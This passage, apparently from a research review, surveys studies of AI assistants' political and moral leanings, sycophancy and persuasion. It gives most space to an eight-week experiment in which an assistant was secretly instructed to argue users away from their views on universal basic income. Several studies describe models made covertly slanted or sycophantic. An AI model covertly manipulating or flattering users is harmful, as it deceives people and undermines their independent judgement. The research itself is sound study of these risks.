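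Western models were relatively favorable to figures who stood for human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavorable to them. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more favorably than the American models did.

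Models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favorable to progressive figures than Grok was, and Alibaba's Qwen was more positive about the United States and Europe than Baidu's model, which mainly serves the Chinese market. Buyl and colleagues also found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, but in Burn-Murdoch's analysis OpenAI's model was close to Gemini, and Grok stood apart. The difference in method could explain this, or the models may have changed since Buyl and colleagues collected their answers in late 2024. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, of the seven chatbots tested, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

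Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each political theme before comparing models by country and language, so their comparisons can't show how much the models have in common. If every model praised supporters of environmental protection equally, that agreement would not appear in the results. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

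Assistants could also help preserve differences between countries by favoring each country's existing policies. In ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots backed a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed, but about 34 percent of the time when the same trade-off was presented as a new proposal. If they do this in every country, they would tend to support a national health service where one exists and advise against creating one where it doesn't.

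### One model in several languages

The same model can answer a question differently in different languages. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The paper links this difference to the influence of state-controlled media on the text that models learn from.

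However, a model that answers differently in Turkish and in English doesn't necessarily share the views of Turkish speakers. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The test used questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence are. For each country, the model answered each question ten times in the languages interviewers had used there, and its average answers were compared with the population's.

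The model's answers varied considerably by language, but they came closest to local opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were also closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each of the two groups were about the same or slightly larger. The pattern depended on the subject:

- **Sex, family and bioethics.** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, the answers clustered around values typical of Western countries. These are among the questions on which real countries moved furthest apart between 1981 and 2022.
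- **Civic rules.** The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strictly than most populations do.
- **Political violence.** Answers varied more from country to country than people's answers did.

If people moved toward the model's answers in their own language, societies would converge on questions of sex and family mainly because non-Western ones became more Western, as Sourati and colleagues predict. But the result comes from a single model, and the method makes countries that share a language look more alike than they would in practice. A question in Spanish gives the model little indication of whether it comes from Mexico or Spain, whereas real users often mention where they live.

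A review of studies on other models also found that assistants tend to reflect a Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male outlook, according to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. They give more weight to individual freedom and fairness, and less to tradition, authority and community. Sourati co-wrote the review, so it does not independently confirm the convergence view. But Wright and colleagues found a similar imbalance in factual claims. For five of the eight countries they checked, models answering in English reflected the English Wikipedia's account of local people and events more than the local-language one. They found no country where the answers clearly reflected the local-language account more.

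### One model with different users

Sycophancy would work against convergence, because people who disagree would get different answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested for a political form of sycophancy that they call ideological mimicry. They asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and varied the signals that might reveal a user's politics.

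One test changed only the politically loaded words in each question. For example, a question might say "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. In the table, a reversal means that the model supported opposite sides of the issue in the two versions. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run, while closed models are available only through the company that makes them.

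| | Reversals, multiple choice | Reversals, open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the reversals among the closed models. It changed sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, compared with no more than 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The closed models still shifted toward the side the wording suggested, but usually not far enough to cross the middle of the scale. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since loaded terms can carry different assumptions.

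Assumptions built into a question affected answers more than single words did. One example is mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. Across all ten models, opposing assumptions moved answers apart by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for opposing terms.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models descriptions of the user. When the description included the user's ideology, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that all 21 models it tested on Brazilian politics moved toward the user's declared side, often by more than the models differed from one another when given no information about the user. They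 shifted most on the economy and security and least on corruption and democratic institutions.

Real users seldom begin by declaring their ideology. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reported a much smaller effect in a test using real accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent the same questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans. They sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans).

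With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 SD, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory therefore made the answers given to Democrats and Republicans differ by less than 0.2 points. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary, and the answers might have differed more if users had asked in their own words instead of using identical questions written by the researchers.

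### Why multiple-choice questions can mislead

Most early tests gave models opinion-poll questionnaires because the results are easy to compare. But few users ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree," and its answers in that format can differ from what it writes freely. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two formats for the open-weight models they tested. Scores from the two formats correlated only moderately (r = 0.58) and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases.

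The direction of the error is hard to predict. Loaded words had larger effects in multiple choice than in open text for nine of the ten models, but built-in assumptions had larger effects in open text for eight of them. Models can also favor an option because of its position in the list, and in the Brazilian test their most common answers were "agree" and "strongly agree" regardless of the statement. A questionnaire with more left-leaning than right-leaning statements could therefore make almost any model look left-wing.

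Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate two technical proposals, a shared customs platform and a system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Only the name of the foreign backer varied in the text. The table shows how much higher the average rating was with American or European Union backing than with Chinese or Russian backing.

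| Model | Western advantage, number only | Western advantage, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 points | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 16 points | 20 points |
| Gemini | 41 points | 22 points |
| DeepSeek | 1 point | 20 points |

When asked only for a numerical rating, the Chinese model appeared neutral and very different from the American ones. When it also had to give reasons, it penalized Chinese and Russian backing about as much as the American models did. Whether the models seem to disagree or largely agree therefore depends on the format. Users who ask an assistant to assess a policy normally get reasons, so the second column is probably closer to what they see. However, each figure comes from only 40 ratings per group of countries and just two proposals.

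Even free-text tests usually query the model through its developer interface. According to CITP Blog, this bypasses the company's standing instructions, the search tools and the memory that shape answers in the product people use.

### Neutrality as a goal

According to Soares and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have published methods for measuring political bias and aim for objectivity that doesn't depend on the user's ideology. In the United States, an executive order by Donald Trump also calls for AI systems to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has said he wants it to reflect his own views more closely.

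De Bie doubts that neutrality is possible, because every answer must emphasize some things over others and people from different cultures disagree about what a neutral choice would be. He told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved." He compares assistants to newspapers and would rather have regulators prevent monopolies than enforce neutrality.

Opinions could become more likely to converge as companies get closer to their goal of having assistants give liberals and conservatives the same answer. Both groups would then be exposed to the same influence, which does not happen when an assistant tells each group what it wants to hear. The effect would depend on what the shared answer contains. If it gives the arguments on both sides, users may learn the same arguments and still disagree. If it favors one side, they could move toward a common position.

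### What assistants have in common

Assistants resemble each other most in how they weigh basic values in everyday moral dilemmas. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 real-world dilemmas and calculated how strongly each model's choices favored each of ten values. These profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people. Someone who asks several assistants about a moral problem would therefore encounter much less variety than someone who asks several friends.

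The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of the human participants as a group. If assistants influence people's opinions in this area, they would pull them toward the average opinion of people like those participants. This would narrow the range of opinion among such people without changing the average, but it could shift the average in societies with different priorities.

These correlations exaggerate how consistent the models are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models' choices formed a coherent ranking. For example, a model that puts care above fairness and fairness above authority should also put care above authority. With the answers pooled, four of the models passed, and their rankings were similar. But GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok were coherent in fewer than half of the separate sets of choices. A single user may therefore get an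 answer that departs from the model's usual ranking. Across millions of users, such departures would largely cancel out, leaving the common ranking.

Similar assistants do little to make moral opinion more alike where people already agree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models gave the same moral verdict 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for human judges. The models often based their verdicts on different grounds than the judges did, so assistants could make people's moral reasoning more alike even where their conclusions already match.

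Assistants have less in common on party politics than on personal morality. Most avoid extreme positions, rarely tell people how to vote, and lean somewhat to the left when they know nothing about the user. But Grok differs from the others on several issues, and researchers have found that every model they tested for this adapts to some extent when users reveal their politics. The shared outlook is clearest on questions such as divorce and homosexuality, where opinion differs greatly between countries. The one model that researchers compared with national surveys on such questions stayed close to Western values in every language. If assistants influence opinion, they are therefore more likely to bring societies closer together on personal morality than to bring rival parties closer on policy.

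## Experiments on moral advice, writing help and political conversation

The shared outlook of AI assistants can make opinion more alike only if using an assistant changes what people think. To test whether it does, researchers have people use one for a relevant task, such as discussing a moral dilemma or writing an essay with suggested wording, and then ask for their views. These experiments measure the effect of such exchanges but not how often they occur in ordinary use, which is the subject of the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

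### Moral advice

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shifts. The researchers gave two versions of GPT-4o opposing moral outlooks. One was deontological, or duty-based, and treated some acts as wrong whatever good they might do. The other was utilitarian and judged acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without help.

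In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject the act. The standard method turns a person's answers into two scores:

utilitarian score = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

duty score = share of beneficial harms rejected / (1 − utilitarian score)

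Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a duty score of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that zero is the average across all three rounds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Version used | Score | Before | During the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
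| Duty-based (60 people) | Duty | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Duty-based (60 people) | Utilitarian | −0.18 (0.75) | −0.34 (0.97) | −0.33 (1.04) |
| Utilitarian (64 people) | Duty | −0.25 (0.77) | −0.30 (1.14) | −0.15 (1.05) |
| Utilitarian (64 people) | Utilitarian | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

Each version raised the score that matched its outlook by more than 0.8, about one standard deviation of participants' initial scores. After two weeks, 57 percent of the effect on duty scores and 83 percent of the effect on utilitarian scores remained, based on a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

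The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to other questions. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. The effects on moral scores were again large, at 0.77 SD for the duty-based version and 0.67 SD for the utilitarian one. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in duty scores lowered support for ten of them, including abortion rights (by 0.52 points), compulsory vaccination (0.44) and the torture of terrorists (0.31). The rise in utilitarian scores had no clear effect on support for any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be.

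The policy estimates are less certain than the effects on moral scores. They cover only the part of the influence that passed through people's duty scores, and they rely on the assumption that these scores shape policy views. A third trait, such as religious belief, could affect both the scores and the policy views.

The standard deviations in the table are the most relevant figures for convergence. They rose in three of the four rows during the discussions and were above their starting levels in all four two weeks later. Everyone in a group talked to the same version, so any shared influence should have made the group's members more alike. Across all 124 people, the variance of duty scores rose from about 0.67 to 1.21 during the discussions. The gap that opened between the two groups accounts for 0.20 of that increase, and growing disagreement within the groups accounts for the other 0.34.

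Part of the spread in duty scores may come from the formula. When someone's utilitarian score is close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so one changed answer can move the duty score a long way. The formula doesn't explain why utilitarian scores also spread out. In the second experiment, their standard deviation was 1.04 among people who used the utilitarian version and 0.77 in the control group. A likely reason is that the AI convinced some people but not others.

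### Writing help

Assistants can also influence people who want only help with wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could accept them word by word. For some of these writers, hidden instructions made the model generate text arguing that social media is good for society, and for others, text arguing that it is bad.

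People who used the favorable version were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical version had an equally large effect in the other direction. Each version also shifted the opinions people gave in a survey after the task, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Among those who had used the favorable version, 45 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Few people noticed the slant, and even among writers who probably disagreed with the model, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

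Jakesch and colleagues made the model strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. Ordinary autocomplete should therefore have a smaller effect than their model did.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers later repeated the test on harder topics, as Dolan reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see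 that individuals' views had shifted. Warning people about the slant before or after they wrote made no difference.

Both teams measured views soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether these shifts last. They also reported only average shifts, but convergence would require the people furthest from the AI's position to move most. That may not have happened, since writers in the social media experiment who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions.

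### Why similar text is not yet similar belief

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) is a good example of the evidence on writing that supports the convergence view. In this experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English, three about their favorite food, public figure and holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which tended to propose pizza or sushi as the food and Christmas as the holiday.

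With AI suggestions, texts from the same country became more alike, and the Indians' texts became more like the Americans'. The change went beyond the choice of topic, since Indians who wrote about their own food and festivals described them more as a Western visitor might.

But the AI had produced about 53 percent of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42 percent of those in the Americans'. Two texts will resemble each other if the same model wrote half of each, even if neither writer has changed their mind. After the writing, the participants completed a survey of ten basic values, and Indians and Americans still differed on eight of them, including tradition and conformity. This is only weak evidence that their beliefs did not change, because Agarwal and colleagues used the survey to confirm that the two nationalities differed, not to compare people who had received suggestions with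 those who had not.

Jakesch and colleagues measured the opinions that the same people expressed in posts and in a survey. Their model shifted opinions by 0.5 SD in the posts but by only about 0.2 SD in the survey. Convenience explains some of the difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model shifted posts by 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

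People's beliefs can also change more than their writing shows. About 30 percent of the people who saw slanted suggestions about standardized testing accepted none of them, yet their attitudes shifted too. If an assistant tilts thousands of posts the same way, readers may also conclude that most others hold that view, even if the writers don't hold it firmly, though none of these experiments followed the readers.

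### Persuasion on instruction and the role of information

Experiments in which an AI openly tries to persuade people show roughly how much a single conversation can change their opinions. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and raised agreement with the model's side by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

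The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effect across all conditions. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point.

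The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When instructed to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg and several of the same researchers later tested the importance of the number of claims more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems competed with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then forced the AI to write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. It made about 12 checkable claims per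 conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared, at least over debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also shortened its messages, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

These findings matter for convergence because ordinary assistants also give a lot of information. If they give everyone much the same claims, they influence everyone in much the same way, and the small benefit from tailoring suggests that a standard answer persuades almost as well as a personal one. But the shared claims could be wrong, and in the 2026 experiments inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

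Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Both studies followed up single conversations, so they can't show whether regular use would renew the effect or whether people would stop responding.

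Neither study reported how the spread of opinion changed, but the 2025 figures suggest that an AI arguing the same side to everyone would tend to bring their opinions closer together. Opponents moved by 15.2 points and the average person by 9.4, so people who already agreed must have moved less, partly because they were closer to the end of the scale. The models in these experiments had instructions to argue for stances across the political spectrum, whereas everyday assistants have no such instructions.

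### Political discussion without instructions to persuade

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examined how talking over a policy with a model affects people's opinions. Each of 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest discussed travel. Everyone rated proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the chat.

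The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced background material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. Organizers survey the participants before and after to learn what the public might think if it had time to consider the issues carefully.

About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy with an AI said it had changed their views. Ratings of proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 points on questions about how AI chatbots should behave. These averages count moves in both directions, including the random changes that occur whenever people answer the same question twice, so they look large next to the figures of Hackenburg and colleagues.

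Average opinion on a proposal tended to move the same way after AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel group did not show this pattern. The six models had similar effects, although users liked some much more than others. These results support the view that assistants draw people toward the conclusions they would reach if better informed.

But opinion did not converge. The standard deviation of ratings fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after AI conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with AI (a rise of 0.03, well within chance). The increase in spread is uncertain because the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence against a clear narrowing is stronger than the evidence for a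 widening.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a model may contradict its user less than a political opponent would. Another possibility is that poll participants met in small groups, where they heard what others believed and had to answer them, whereas each AI user was alone with the model. The choice of topics also limits the result, because more than half of the proposals were about chatbots and the researchers left out issues such as immigration, where the facts had changed since the polls.

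### Agreeable assistants

Other experiments tested whether sycophancy pushes people apart. The most direct test in politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), which covered four highly polarized issues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that sycophancy makes people more confident. But according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the Rathje experiment. Attitudes changed only in some comparisons, with models that the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic or the opposite.

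Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes in two experiments with 1,604 participants (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, people read a reply to an invented dilemma. In the other, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side readily or did not. People who talked to the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship. If both parties to a quarrel consulted such a model, they would presumably end up further apart.

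Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison was between two kinds of AI and had no group without AI. So the sycophantic model may have made people less conciliatory, or the other model may have made them more so.

Their own experiment, which included people who made decisions without AI, found convergence. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, redistributing a prize, estimating a tax bill or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided alone or chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary model or one instructed to be more supportive.

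The ordinary model was sycophantic, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the way the user was already leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that AI would push the two sides apart. The more sycophantic model weakened the convergence but didn't drive people further apart than they would have been without AI.

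Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that users learn from the answers and discount the flattery. Someone who expects an assistant to give three reasons for their side and two against will treat that balance as neutral. Convergence was larger when the model stated more facts and raised more opposing points, which fits the evidence that dense information is what persuades people. It was smaller among people who seldom use AI and may not yet expect flattery.

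The main uncertainty is whether this effect extends to politics. Most of the tasks were unfamiliar puzzles or money decisions, which don't involve party loyalty. The effect was similar in tasks with and without a moral side, but a moral task such as sharing three dollars with a stranger is very different from a dispute over abortion.

### Which experiments measured spread

Most of these experiments report only how far the average moved.

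| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Change in spread | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Averages and SDs of moral scores | SDs mostly rose | Two weeks |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Averages, SDs and the party gap | Small, uncertain rise in SD; party gap unchanged | Same session |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between people leaning opposite ways | Gap narrowed by 0.22 SD | Same session |
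| Agarwal and colleagues | Similarity of texts | Texts grew more alike | Same session |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Averages | Not reported | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Averages | Not reported | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Averages | Not reported | Five to ten months |

Findings on whether AI conversations narrow opinion may appear to conflict partly because studies use different measures. Suppose two camps of equal size average 40 and 60 on an opinion scale, each with a standard deviation of 20. After talking to an assistant, the camps average 42 and 58, but some members have moved much more than others, raising the standard deviation within each camp to 21. The gap between the averages has shrunk from 20 points to 16, while the total variance has risen slightly, from 500 to 505. A researcher who measured only the gap would report convergence,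 but one who measured the standard deviation of the whole group would not.

No experiment in the table measured how far apart two societies' opinions were before and after people used an assistant. Only Agarwal and colleagues compared two countries, and they compared essays about food, celebrities and holidays.

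## Eight weeks of ordinary assistant use, and how often politics comes up

Velez and colleagues built an assistant to test how much it would persuade people who chose their own topics. They let thousands of Americans use it for everyday purposes and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them. It persuaded people far less than in a conventional experiment. Politics takes up only a small share of recorded real conversations with assistants, which helps explain the result.

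### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The assistant worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email in the summer of 2026. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that people would get used to the assistant and come to trust it.

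They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It argued against UBI with supporters, for it with opponents, and for a randomly assigned side with people who were neutral. The assistant was told to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and to keep its argument to a sentence or two.

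The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. In the final survey, Velez and colleagues assigned 632 of these people to one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view of UBI, as in a conventional persuasion experiment. About four-fifths of the 632 took part. Everyone else who completed the survey chatted about autumn.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because people should be easy to persuade about it. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it can come up naturally in conversations about money or work.

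| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the assistant was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The effect of the hidden arguments is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The 1-point shift on the yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. None of the weekly surveys showed a significant effect, and there was no sign that influence was building up.

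### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can persuade someone only if it reaches them and they accept it. A conventional experiment guarantees the first step by showing participants the message. Simon argues that making a message persuasive is easier than getting people's attention or changing views they already hold.

In ordinary use, the assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations with the group it was meant to persuade. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had not encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. This helped, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered UBI.

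Some people heard UBI mentioned without hearing an argument for the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share who heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people who received the message:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If delivery had been the only obstacle, the people who received the message would have moved by about 0.36 SD, and the whole group by about 0.18 SD on average. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the small result, because failing to reach people cut the effect only roughly in half, and the message's weaker effect on those it did reach cut it by a further factor of five.

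The effect was probably weak partly because a brief remark in a conversation about something else contains little of the dense information that makes assistants persuasive. Opinions probably also had time to drift back. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone might have read the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations in the 24 hours before that survey had given the assistant a chance to bring up UBI, the average effect was larger, at 0.099 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because the people who talked about money or work that day may have differed from the rest.

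More exposure didn't produce more persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. A few passing remarks may have no more influence than one. People who often discuss the economy may also have firmer views about it.

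However, the test could easily have missed a real effect of dose, because the top and bottom thirds differed by only about one conversation. If each conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. The result is weak evidence about what would happen if people heard 50 such arguments instead of two.

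A pilot during the first four weeks suggests that an assistant's slant persuades people much more when they have come to discuss the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 SD, five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI. The effect had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD after nine weeks. Since the slant was hidden in the pilot too, secrecy doesn't by itself prevent persuasion.

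### What users noticed

People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more inclined to say that the assistant was biased and that it was trying to persuade them, each by a little over 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages during the experiment.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. It could have its assistant raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice, and outside researchers could detect the change by testing the assistant's answers.

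This is reassuring about deliberate manipulation, but opinions could converge without it. An assistant that leans toward certain values because of its training can express them whenever a user asks, even if it never brings them up unprompted. Users may also find this lean harder to notice if every assistant they try has it.

### What the experiment leaves open

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, and they chose an issue without strong party loyalties. Other features may have made persuasion harder. The instruction called for restraint, participants knew they might encounter persuasive information, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. Participants were also more Democratic and voted more regularly than registered voters in the three states.

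Eight weeks is short compared with the broadcast cases, in which people often had access to a channel for years. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but canceled it because the initial effect was so small, so it is unclear whether that effect lasted.

The most important limitation for the study of convergence is that the comparison groups also used an assistant, so the experiment measures only what a hidden instruction adds to an assistant's influence. If ordinary use of DeepSeek and Claude moved all three groups' opinions of UBI in the same direction, the comparison would not show it.

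The direction of the arguments also differs from what people would encounter in everyday use. Because the assistant was instructed to argue against each person's own view, it pushed supporters and opponents toward each other. Opponents of UBI moved toward it by 0.057 SD and supporters moved away from it by 0.022 SD, so the gap between them shrank by about 0.08 SD. In the open conversations, the gap shrank by about 0.6 SD. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer would not necessarily narrow the gap.

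The experiment covered one issue, whereas an assistant's outlook could affect its answers on hundreds. Small shifts in the same direction on many issues could add up to a larger change in a person's general outlook. The total effect depends on how many people use assistants and what they talk about with them.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by December it was reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, which would be about one person in seven worldwide. The true number is probably lower because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

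Surveys avoid this problem. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. ChatGPT reached 44 percent of adults, Gemini about a quarter, and Grok and Claude about a tenth or fewer each. Grok's different political position therefore affects relatively few people directly.

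Use also varies by age. Among adults under 50, 57 percent used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. Most nonusers did not expect to start within a year. If assistants change opinion mainly among the young, they could widen differences between generations while making young people more alike. However, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, so AI-written answers also reach many people who never open an assistant.

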